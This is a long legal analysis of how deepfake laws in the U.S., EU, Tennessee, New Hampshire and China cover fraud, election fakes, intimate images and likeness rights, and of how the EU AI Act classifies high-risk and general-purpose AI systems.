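Whether the voice note is illegal depends on its content. Using it to request money from the acquaintance is fraud, and including a threat may make it extortion. The FBI issued two warnings in 2025 about criminals who impersonated senior U.S. officials in messages. A note that is merely embarrassing may break no law, and a rule broad enough to cover it would also cover a lot of harmless mimicry among friends.

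Existing laws offer little protection against deepfakes in political advertisements. Fraud law doesn't apply because no money changes hands. The right of publicity also helps little, since New York's version excludes newsworthy uses and matters of public interest. The remaining option is a defamation claim, which is slow and, for a public official, hard to prove.

### Did fraud need a new law?

The best argument against a separate crime of "fraud by deepfake" is that prosecutors would gain little from it. They can already seek 20 years for wire fraud, whereas Minnesota's election deepfake law usually allows 90 days. They also don't have to prove that AI was involved, which helps because, as the FBI observes, synthetic content is becoming harder to detect. The new crime would require that proof and so cover fewer cases. Defendants might also argue, as Lovo did, that the specific law had displaced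 the general one.

On this view, the problem is that the criminals are hard to reach, and the evidence supports this. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor. Americans and others reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025. Amending the wire fraud statute would not help American courts reach people running a scam compound in Cambodia.

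Recoveries are small compared with losses. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an IC3 team asks the banks involved to freeze the money. It did this 3,900 times in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The frozen money equals about 3% of all losses reported to IC3, and freezing it does not guarantee that victims get it back. The team froze about $33 million for people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $7.7 billion in the same year.

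Prosecution figures are less complete, because the FBI's report counts arrests in particular operations and doesn't trace complaints to convictions. The FBI's work with Indian police led to about 175 arrests in 2025. That year IC3 received more than 80,000 complaints about the two types of fraud most associated with call centers, with losses above $2.9 billion. The ratio of arrests to complaints is very low, but it somewhat exaggerates the failure of enforcement, since a few people can defraud many. In one December raid, Indian police arrested six people over a scheme with more than 600 American victims.

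None of these figures is specific to AI, so they can't show whether deepfake cases are harder to solve than others. But they make it unlikely that the problem is a missing criminal offense. The FBI had more success freezing transfers at banks and warning people while they were being scammed. In 2025 it contacted 3,780 people who were in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam, 78% of whom didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million.

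The same evidence counts against the broader argument that no new law of any kind was needed. If the culprits are out of reach, the victim's best hope is often a bank, a cryptocurrency exchange or an advertising platform, and general law requires relatively little of those companies. New duties for these companies needn't mention AI. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to reimburse most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, and victims don't have to work out whether the voice on the phone was real. Such a rule has drawbacks, including slower payments and perhaps less careful customers, but it directly addresses the remedy gap.

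The argument is weakest when someone copies a person's identity without defrauding anybody. HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) cites a 2024 U.S. Copyright Office report, which concluded that "new federal legislation is urgently needed". The Office wanted a right for everyone, whether or not their voice had commercial value. Lehrman and Sage had a good claim because they lived in New York and Lovo was selling their voices. Someone with the same complaint in another state, or against a person who gave the clone away for free, might have had no claim.

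## How lawmakers have closed gaps

Lawmakers can close a gap in a use-based rule in four main ways. They can add the missing use to the list, give everyone a general right over their own voice and likeness, put duties on the companies that make the tools, or write a catch-all clause for unlisted cases. A ban that the European Union began applying on December 2, 2026, both adds an entry to a list and puts a duty on toolmakers.

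### The EU's ban on nudification systems

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists prohibited practices. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay deadlines for other parts of it, and did not suggest adding sexual deepfakes to the list. Five weeks later, users of X were asking Grok to undress women in photos. In March 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a ban on sexual deepfakes to their own version of the amendments, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

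The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the final text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The EU published it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on July 24, it entered into force on July 27, and companies had until December 2 to comply. A little over eleven months passed between Musk's Christmas Eve promotion of Grok's editing feature and the first day of the ban. That is quick for EU legislation, and it probably would have taken longer if lawmakers had not already been discussing a bill to amend the Act. The FCC took only 18 days to cover the fake Biden call, but it was interpreting an old phrase rather than changing a list.

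The ban covers child sexual abuse material. It also covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The ban applies to providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) in two situations, which the law firm Cooley describes.

One is that the system's intended purpose is to make such material, as with an app sold for undressing people in photos. The other doesn't depend on what the provider intended. It has three elements:

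- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the provider built and trained the system, or of what the system lets users do.
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material, even under foreseeable misuse, and that correct any misuse the provider observes or hears about.

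This safeguards test makes the ban partly capability-based. A general image generator can violate it because the system can make nudes, even if its maker never wanted that. But capability matters only in relation to this one listed harm.

Some of the wording will cause disputes. "Reproducible" suggests that one strange failure is not enough, and "reliably" is not defined by a number. A filter that stops 99% of attempts sounds reliable, but it would let through 10,000 images in a million attempts. Models with downloadable weights raise a harder problem, because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. If an hour of retraining on a home computer counts as a "significant technical modification", the original developer is not responsible for the result. If it doesn't, there may be no safeguard the developer could add that would satisfy the test.

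The EU's AI Office would enforce the ban against a system like Grok. Cuatrecasas explains that the Office has exclusive power over systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and over systems embedded in very large online platforms. The ban has no exemption for systems already on the market.

### What the ban still misses

An ordinary bikini edit is probably outside the ban, as it is outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The regulation supports this reading, since changing an existing picture doesn't count as "manipulation" if the change neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of any sexual activity shown, even if the result is humiliating. It is again unclear whether images of people in transparent fabric or explicit poses are covered. The timing suggests that the Grok episode prompted the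 ban, but much of what Grok posted was milder than what the EU has prohibited.

The ban may still reduce the number of clothed images. A provider that must reliably prevent nudity has a reason to block requests that come close to it, such as a request for a bikini made of string. But that would be the provider's choice, and a company that can precisely distinguish swimwear from nudity could keep offering swimwear edits.

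This ban does not cover fraud. It does not apply to a system that clones a senator's voice for a fake investment advertisement, even if the scam was foreseeable and the safeguards were weak, because the system makes no intimate material. Legislators could have applied the safeguards test to any unlawful impersonation, but they limited it to intimate material, the harm that was in the news.

The ban may also not cover the people who type the requests. It applies to "deployers" who use a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional activity. If a student uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo, that is therefore a matter for national criminal law. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize making such deepfakes and then sharing them publicly, but gives them until June 2027 to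 do so. The AI Act also doesn't give the classmate a claim for damages.

### Duties on toolmakers

The idea of regulating the tool predates the Grok episode. In *Combatting deepfakes*, a policy paper from the campaign group Control AI, Miotti and Wasil (2024) argued that a law aimed only at users will fail because billions of people can use the technology, while a few developers and hosting companies supply it. They wanted developers to be liable for negligence unless they took reasonable steps to stop their models from making deepfakes. They also wanted to require companies that offer models or computing power to monitor customers and cut off those who misused the service. Their precedents included satellite-navigation chips, which manufacturers must design to stop working above certain speeds so that nobody can use them in missiles.

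A British bill introduced in November 2023 would have made it a crime to supply equipment intending to enable intimate-image offenses. Miotti and Wasil objected that a toolmaker could claim to be helping people edit pictures of themselves, even if most customers used the tool for something else. The EU's safeguards test avoids this problem because it depends on what the provider could foresee and prevent, rather than on what it intended.

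In early 2024, Miotti and Wasil could describe the developers of powerful generative models as "a handful of groups". That description is less accurate now. Zyphra's voice-cloning model runs on a phone, and nobody can monitor what users do with a downloaded copy. Miotti and Wasil wanted providers to keep models behind an online service because they recognized that developers can't withdraw software after its release. A duty on toolmakers therefore comes too late for models already in circulation.

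Article 50 of the AI Act imposes a weaker kind of duty, requiring providers of generative systems to add a machine-readable mark showing that content is artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and to older ones since December 2. It doesn't depend on how the content is used, so it covers both a fake advertisement and a birthday card.

Masnick objected to the marking duty in August, in a post on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, after Anthropic explained how it would watermark text. He argued that the threat behind the rule "never really materialized" and that the rule would mostly burden people who use the tools properly. His claim about the threat is hard to accept for images and voices, though more plausible for text. His argument about the burden is stronger, because a scammer can choose a tool that adds no mark, while a student or an office worker will usually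 use a mainstream product that does.

### A general right over voice and likeness

A legislature can also protect the person instead of listing harmful uses. Tennessee did this in 2024 with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act. The state's older law protected names, photographs and likenesses, mainly against unauthorized advertising. The ELVIS Act added voices and defined a voice to include a simulation of it, so a plaintiff doesn't need the judge-made rule that Bette Midler relied on in California.

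The Act also created a claim against anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person has not authorized it. It doesn't require an advertisement, an election or nudity. A schoolteacher in Tennessee could probably use it to sue someone who posts a clone of her voice, even if that person charges nothing.

Tennessee's duty on toolmakers is narrower than the EU's. It covers software whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. This would cover a company selling a clone of one actor's voice, as Lovo allegedly did. The maker of a general voice-cloning service could argue that the service's main function is lawful, even if the maker did nothing to stop misuse.

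The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. Four senators released a draft in October 2023, and a revised bill followed in April 2025. It would let people license or refuse digital replicas of themselves, require platforms to remove unauthorized ones after a complaint, and impose liability for products designed primarily to make them. It would also override many newer state laws on the subject. It was still a bill in April 2026, according to *Deepfakes and the Law*, a report from CAID, a research center at the University of Denver.

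Denmark's government proposed another version in 2025, as an amendment to its Copyright Act. It would prohibit sharing a realistic digital imitation of someone's appearance, voice or movements without consent, except for parody and satire, and protection would last for 50 years after death. The remedies were removal and compensation, not prison, so the proposal was meant to address the remedy gap as well as the scope gap. Like Tennessee's claim, it would not cover a fake that its maker never shares with the public.

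### Four general deepfake offenses

New Hampshire, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Washington have made some deepfakes a crime without limiting the offense to elections or sexual images. The four laws rely on the maker's purpose, but they describe it differently.

New Hampshire's deepfake law is the broadest. New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, in force since January 2025, covers any media in which someone has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that the person appears to say or do something they never did. Creating, distributing or presenting such a fake is a felony if the purpose is "embarrassing, harassing, entrapping, defaming, extorting" or otherwise harming the person's finances or reputation. If the fake leads to the person's arrest, the maker commits a separate felony and must pay the person's legal costs. According to its title in AGORA's *New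 Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)*, the bill also creates a private claim.

Washington's 2025 law applies to someone who knowingly passes off a forged likeness as genuine, with intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or "for any other unlawful purpose". Pennsylvania's 2025 law requires intent to defraud or injure and sets a higher penalty for fraud. New Jersey punishes people who make or share deepfakes to further another crime. This adds a penalty but does little to cover uses that were previously legal, because the planned act must already be illegal.

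The table applies four of these newer laws to harms that older laws did not cover. It assumes that the person depicted did not consent and that the maker is a private individual.

| Fake | EU ban (on providers) | Tennessee (civil claim) | New Hampshire (felony) | Washington (crime) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini edit of a stranger, posted publicly | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if meant to embarrass or harass | Only if passed off as real, with intent to harass |
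| Senator's face in a fake cryptocurrency advertisement | No | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Political video with invented insults, a year before an election | No | Possibly, depending on free-speech law | Yes, if meant to harm the senator's reputation and not satire | Doubtful |
| Voice note to one acquaintance, as a joke | No | No | Possibly, if meant to embarrass | No |

New Hampshire's statute may not cover the cryptocurrency advertisement because it lists only harms to the person depicted. A scammer who uses a senator's face wants the viewers' money and may not care about the senator's reputation. Wire fraud law covers the scam, but it is odd that a statute filed under "Fraud" in the state's criminal code may miss the most common kind of deepfake fraud when it could make an unkind joke between friends a felony.

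### New Hampshire's first deepfake trial

The first prosecution under New Hampshire's law was over a video mocking a police officer. In February 2025, police in Laconia arrested Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old known online for motorcycle stunts, for disobeying an officer. Cole allegedly posted footage from Officer John Skehan's body camera, with the audio altered to make Skehan appear to say different things. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that prosecutors charged Cole with two felonies and that he turned down a plea offer. Cole's lawyer argued that the video was satire or parody, which the statute exempts.

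A jury found Cole not guilty on both counts in September 2026, Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. As in Kramer's case, the jury gave no reasons, so it is uncertain why it acquitted Cole.

Prosecutors in the New Hampshire deepfake case had to prove that someone digitally altered the officer's voice, with or without AI, and the police had the original recording to compare with the video. The statute mentions AI only in its definitions and in an exemption for fakes that depend on a human impressionist working without it. Proof of AI would therefore matter if the defense claimed a person had imitated Skehan's voice, and the published accounts don't mention such a claim. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the case as a warning about how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated, an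 explanation that fits the statute poorly.

The satire exemption is a more likely explanation, since the defense had announced it months earlier. Jurors may also have doubted that Cole meant to harm Skehan. Either way, the law covered this kind of video in principle, and the prosecution failed on the conditions meant to exclude harmless or protected speech. The verdict does not settle whether the statute is constitutional.

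### China's rules on a technique

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, define their scope by technique. They apply to online services that use generative algorithms to produce or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The examples in the definition, which include face swapping and voice conversion, are explicitly not exhaustive. The rules therefore cover a live voice changer provided by an online service, whereas American courts would have to decide whether it produces an "artificial voice".

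The duties fall mainly on the service. It must verify users' identities, add technical marks to synthetic content and put visible labels on content that might confuse the public. If it offers tools for editing faces or voices, it must prompt users to notify the person depicted and get that person's separate consent. These duties apply whether the user is making a fake advertisement, a pornographic video or a joke.

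This approach closes many scope gaps, but it doesn't cover a person who runs downloaded software at home, because that person isn't using an online service. The rules also prohibit using deep synthesis to produce content that Chinese law already bans, which includes a good deal of political speech. Identity checks make anonymous satire dangerous in a country that punishes it. A democracy could copy the consent prompts and labels without the censorship, but it would still have to decide whether to require identification from everyone who edits a face.

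### Catch-all clauses and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the best-known catch-all in arms control. It counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A "toxic chemical" is any chemical whose action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

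The treaty also has lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors monitor. But a chemical that isn't on a schedule can still be a chemical weapon.

Chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules because industry and water companies use large amounts of it. Investigators for the treaty's enforcement body could still call it a chemical weapon when they concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped a cylinder of it on a hospital in 2017. The Novichok nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the schedules either, but the attack still violated the treaty. The treaty's members added that family of chemicals to the schedules in 2019, which improved monitoring.

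Deepfake laws usually use one list to set both what is prohibited and who has specific duties, so conduct missing from the list is lawful under that statute. Drafters could instead write a general clause that prohibits using a realistic fake of a person to cause certain kinds of serious harm, and use a list of common cases only to determine who must add labels, keep records or respond to complaints within 48 hours.

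The comparison has limits because people have many innocent reasons to imitate each other, while almost nobody has an innocent reason to hold nerve agents. The Convention can therefore presume that a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose. An American law that treated every realistic fake as illegal unless its maker had an approved purpose would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A usable catch-all for deepfakes would have to name the forbidden purposes instead. Washington's law does this with "any other unlawful purpose", which covers only what some other law already prohibits.

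Courts may also read a catch-all more narrowly than its words allow. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's car, mailbox and doorknob, and the rival suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The chemicals fit the statute's definition, but as with McBoyle's airplane, that wasn't enough to support a federal conviction. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case.

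### What breadth costs

Much of the harm falls on satire, even where the law exempts it. Cole spent about a year under indictment on two felony charges before being acquitted. A defendant with less confidence in the defense might have taken the plea offer, and people who read about the case might decide not to post a video at all. New Hampshire's list of purposes makes this worse because it includes embarrassing someone, which good satire is often meant to do. Tennessee exempts satire and commentary to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, so courts have to decide where the exemption ends.

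Dubbing causes a different problem. Software can now translate a film and adjust the actors' voices and lips to match. The result fits New Hampshire's definition of a deepfake, since each actor appears to say words they never said, and only the law's purpose element protects the studio from liability. A likeness right has no such element, so the studio needs permission. This requirement is reasonable for a film star with a contract, but more awkward for a documentary that translates old interviews with dozens of people, some of them dead, whose heirs may be hard to find.

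Researchers need deepfakes to build and test detectors. Most can use consenting volunteers, and most laws based on a harmful purpose would not apply to them. Testing the safeguards that the EU now requires is legally riskier. A company can check whether its system will undress an adult who has agreed to the test, but it cannot lawfully run an equivalent test for children, and an outside tester who got past the safeguards would have produced illegal material. According to Cuatrecasas, the EU's ban allows any defense that national law gives people who handle such material with legal authority. Researchers in countries without a clear defense may decide not to test, which would leave providers to judge their own safeguards.

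### Why narrow bills pass more often

American legislatures have introduced more than 400 deepfake bills since 2019, by CAID's count. About 130 concerned elections, about 40 concerned intimate images, and well over 200 fell into a general category that includes fraud, digital replicas and watermarking. CAID finds that the general bills become law less often than the narrow ones.

CAID's figures on deepfake legislation are not fully reliable. It reports about 12 enactments among roughly 200 bills that regulate deepfakes and calls this 8%, but 12 of 200 is 6%. Its table adds up to about 23 enacted laws of every kind, yet it also says more than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes alone. It lists Indiana and Michigan among the states where nobody has introduced a deepfake bill, but both have election deepfake laws. For election bills, it gives the number that "advanced" (69), not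 the number that passed. It sorted the bills by words in their titles, so an election bill with a vague title would be counted in the general category.

The direction of the finding is still believable because other counts support it. Thirty-one states have election deepfake laws and every state has some law on intimate images, but general offenses like New Hampshire's are still unusual.

According to CAID, narrow bills are easier to pass because they follow a familiar template. The sponsor identifies a victim, defines the harmful act, attaches a penalty and refers to an existing part of the criminal code. Legislators from both parties can support a label on fake campaign ads without taking a position on AI in general. A broad bill has more opponents because it affects film studios, platforms, software companies and comedians, and it may need a new agency or technical standard. But the limits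 that make a bill easy to pass, such as a named victim, a short period and a particular kind of image, also leave other harms uncovered.

Broad bills can still pass. Tennessee's legislature passed the ELVIS Act with no votes against it. The state has a large music industry, musicians and record companies wanted the law, and the act amended a statute that Tennessee had enforced for decades. Those conditions may be hard to reproduce for a bill protecting people whose voices have no market value, such as schoolteachers.

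## The EU AI Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses

Each deepfake law deals with a particular kind of harm. The European Union's AI Act applies the same method to the whole economy, listing uses from exam grading to border control. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The first draft had no rules on models and relied almost entirely on what a system was for.

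### How the Act classifies a system

Article 5's list of prohibited practices includes using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and, with some exceptions, reading people's emotions at work or in school. The ban on systems that make nonconsensual intimate images is the newest entry. A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

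High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet detailed requirements before selling them. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (Sharma, Koysev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotic arm for rehabilitation that reads a patient's brain signals.

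Annex III lists uses directly, with 25 entries in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It includes software that scores people for loans, for example, but not software that detects financial fraud.

Nearly every entry on the high-risk list contains the words "intended to be used", and the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine the intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, which by definition falls outside it. Most harm from deepfakes is misuse in this sense. A face-swapping app does not become high-risk just because its provider expects some customers to use it for fraud.

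The high-risk label matters because many obligations depend on it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Act's technical chapter into single obligations and counts 87 for high-risk systems. Four raters sorted them and found that only a minority directly addressed something that can go wrong with AI, such as incomplete training data. Most required a process or a document, and one requires providers to put their contact details in the instructions. Inspectors need records, but wrongly labelling a system high-risk burdens providers with unnecessary paperwork, while wrongly leaving the label off removes all 87 obligations.

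### Leaving the list and adding to it

A system that matches an Annex III entry can still escape under Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended in July 2026. The system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
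- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The European Commission uses visa applications to illustrate the boundary. Software that files documents into fixed folders and flags exact duplicates can be exempt. If it also marks documents as "useful" or "less useful", it evaluates the evidence and stays high-risk. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their traits or behavior, can never use the exemption.

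The Commission treats these four conditions as exhaustive, so the exemption is itself a list and has the usual weaknesses of one. Meeting any condition is enough to qualify without separate proof that the system is harmless, and such proof can't substitute for meeting a condition. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but those that claim the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which gives regulators a record to check. A provider that concludes its system falls outside Annex III altogether doesn't have to register it.

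Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, so the list should be quicker to update than an American statute. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers factors such as whether harm has already occurred, whether people can opt out, and how easily a bad outcome can be reversed. Parliament or the Council can block an addition.

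The Commission could probably add software for making election deepfakes to the high-risk list, since democratic processes are one of the eight areas it covers. No area obviously covers fraud by private criminals, fake endorsements or hacking tools. Adding those would take full legislation, as the intimate-image ban did. The Commission must review the list every year, but for harms outside the eight areas it can only propose a new law.

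### The 2021 draft and general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose. This suited the products the Commission had in mind, such as a program sold to banks for scoring borrowers, but not a language model that could score borrowers, write poems or summarize a court judgment, and whose developer intended no particular one of these uses.

The Council noticed the problem about a year before ChatGPT appeared. A compromise text of November 2021 would have left general-purpose systems outside the rules unless somebody gave them a regulated purpose. By December 2022, the Council's text instead applied high-risk requirements, with details to follow, to any general-purpose system that *might* be used for a listed purpose. Providers could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good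 faith.

In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) argued that this was unworkable. A provider would have had to analyze the risks of every listed use its model could serve, including uses that no customer had in mind. They also thought the definition was so broad that it covered simple image-recognition software. They wanted most high-risk duties to fall on the companies that put a model to a particular use, with a smaller set of duties for developers.

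Parliament's version of June 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" duties that applied however the models were used. France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules late in the negotiations, but the December 2023 deal included them, and they became a separate chapter of the Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class defined partly by training compute, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

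This history is good evidence that a list of intended uses cannot by itself govern a technology with no set use. Legislators started with such a list and could have kept adding to it, but they decided they needed something else. The history is weaker evidence about what else is needed, because they settled the model chapter's content in a hurry and under heavy lobbying. They also kept the list, so a chatbot can be subject to the model chapter because of the model inside it and to the high-risk rules because of what it is sold to do.

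### Deepfake generators and voice cloning

A general deepfake generator is not listed in Annex III, even if political campaigns use it. The entry on elections covers systems intended to influence whether or how people vote. The European Commission counts chatbots that argue for a candidate, software that targets political ads and apps that match voters with parties as covered. It excludes a system that only drafts campaign material for a party to review and deliver, because it considers this help with preparation. The same reasoning would probably exclude software that makes a fake video of an opponent, although the video may change more votes than the targeting software that delivers it.

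The main duties for deepfakes come from Article 50, which applies whether or not a use is listed in Annex III. Providers must add a machine-readable mark, and Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) also describes a duty on deployers to tell viewers when they are seeing a deepfake. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 required a label even if nobody meant to deceive. The Act allows a more discreet disclosure for obviously artistic or satirical works, so that it doesn't spoil them.

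Article 50 has no election window and no list of protected candidates. A European campaign that made the Ossoff video would have had to disclose clearly that it was fake, whether it released the video a year before the vote or the day before. But someone who only reposts a fake has probably not "deployed" the system that made it, and the Act's definition of a deployer again excludes private users. Article 50 also requires only disclosure, so a campaign that labels an invented insult as fake has complied, and the target is left with defamation law.

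The Act treats a voice-cloning service in much the same way. The service isn't high-risk, because the biometric entries cover identifying people, sorting them by sensitive traits and reading their emotions, but not copying their voices. Its output needs a machine-readable mark. If an automated agent uses the cloned voice to talk to people, the provider must also design the agent so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A live voice changer's output probably needs the mark too, since the tool substantially alters the speaker's voice. The American robocall statute is much less clear about voice changers.

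Article 5 may cover some voice fraud, because it prohibits systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort someone's behavior in a way that causes significant harm. An automated caller built to imitate people's relatives and ask for money would probably qualify. The ban is harder to apply to a company that supplied an ordinary cloning tool, because the customer chose to use it deceptively. Scammers already ignore fraud law, so they are also unlikely to comply with the AI Act's labeling requirement.

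### A general chatbot that screens job applicants

Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission reads this broadly, so a tool that only produces a shortlist is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. A specialist product for ranking CVs is clearly covered, but a general chatbot is harder to classify because its provider may never have mentioned hiring.

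The draft guidelines deal with this by basing a product's intended purpose on how the provider presents it. If the provider offers a chatbot for all kinds of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the chatbot's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a manager using the chatbot to sort job applicants. The approach closely resembles the Council's 2022 text and has the same weakness. Taken literally, it classifies any chatbot sold as a general-purpose assistant as high-risk unless the provider excludes every listed use throughout its documents. Providers will presumably write those exclusions, and some customers will ignore them.

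An employer who pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot whose provider has clearly ruled out use in hiring may take on the provider's obligations. Article 25 imposes them on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A ten-person company could then be responsible for risk management and technical documentation on a system it can't inspect. It is uncertain whether this kind of casual use "modifies" the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

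Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limits of their models but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know those limits. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, would divide responsibility according to what each party knows and controls. That seems fairer than giving the whole burden to either the chatbot company or the ten-person employer, but it would also make it harder for a rejected applicant to find out who was at fault.

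A small change in an AI system's task can determine whether it counts as high-risk. A chatbot that turns an employer's list of duties and skills into a job description is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. If it chooses the required skills itself, it influences who can get the job and is no longer exempt.

### Infrastructure

Annex III's entry on infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital networks, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The draft guidelines narrow this considerably. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect people or property from physical harm in one of the named sectors, and a member state must have designated the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive.

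The last condition means that identical software can be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at another. This is a problem for providers, who must classify a system before selling it, because operators don't have to tell suppliers that they are critical entities. The Commission responds that operators can demand compliance in their contracts.

The examples of high-risk systems include a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a translation tool that helps a transport control center talk to drivers. A system that only defends the electricity grid against hackers is not high-risk, because the Commission separates safety components from cybersecurity components. Someone who reads "critical infrastructure" on the list might reasonably expect it to cover such a system. The gap is only partial, because other EU laws deal with cybersecurity.

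Sharma and colleagues tested a less familiar case, AI that decides which researchers get time on scarce graphics processors in publicly funded computing centers. Such a system could affect careers, but Annex III doesn't mention it. They consider a high-risk classification plausible because of foreseeable misuse and the effect on access. The draft guidelines make that unlikely, because foreseeable misuse isn't part of a system's intended purpose and allocating computing time doesn't protect anyone from physical harm. If the centers' decisions are unfair, researchers will have to rely on the centers' own rules or on discrimination law.

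| System | High-risk? | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| General deepfake generator | No | Provider marks output; deployer discloses deepfakes |
| Voice-cloning service | No | The same, and automated agents must reveal that they are AI |
| Chatbot built to win votes for a candidate | Yes | High-risk requirements; revealing that it is AI |
| General chatbot that ranks job applicants | Yes, if the provider hasn't clearly excluded hiring; otherwise the employer may become the provider | High-risk requirements |
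| Chatbot that writes a job description from the employer's list | Exempt under Article 6(3) | Documented self-assessment; registration |
| AI that allocates scarce computing time | Probably not | No high-risk requirements |
| Tool used only to defend a power grid from hackers | No | No high-risk requirements |

### How many systems are high-risk?

When it proposed the Act, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organization that promotes business use of AI, tested this estimate on 106 systems used in company departments such as marketing, production and human resources. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk but could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share of its sample could have been from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases mostly concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product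 safety.

The institute chose its systems to cover a range of business functions, so its percentages don't describe the European market. The 40% is more informative, because it reflects how often people who had studied the draft closely and had a description of each system couldn't apply it. *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer and colleagues, 2023) examined AI products and projects from a German database. It found that the 2021 draft would regulate only about 30% of them and, again, that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

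Both studies used drafts, and the final text and the Commission's examples have since settled some of those doubts, so the unclear share would probably be smaller today. But the Annex III part of the draft guidelines runs to 147 pages, which suggests that the annex's 25 short entries need a lot of interpretation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can rule definitively on what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

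### The delay to December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending law of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in Annex I products to August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The Commission had requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026.

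The law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

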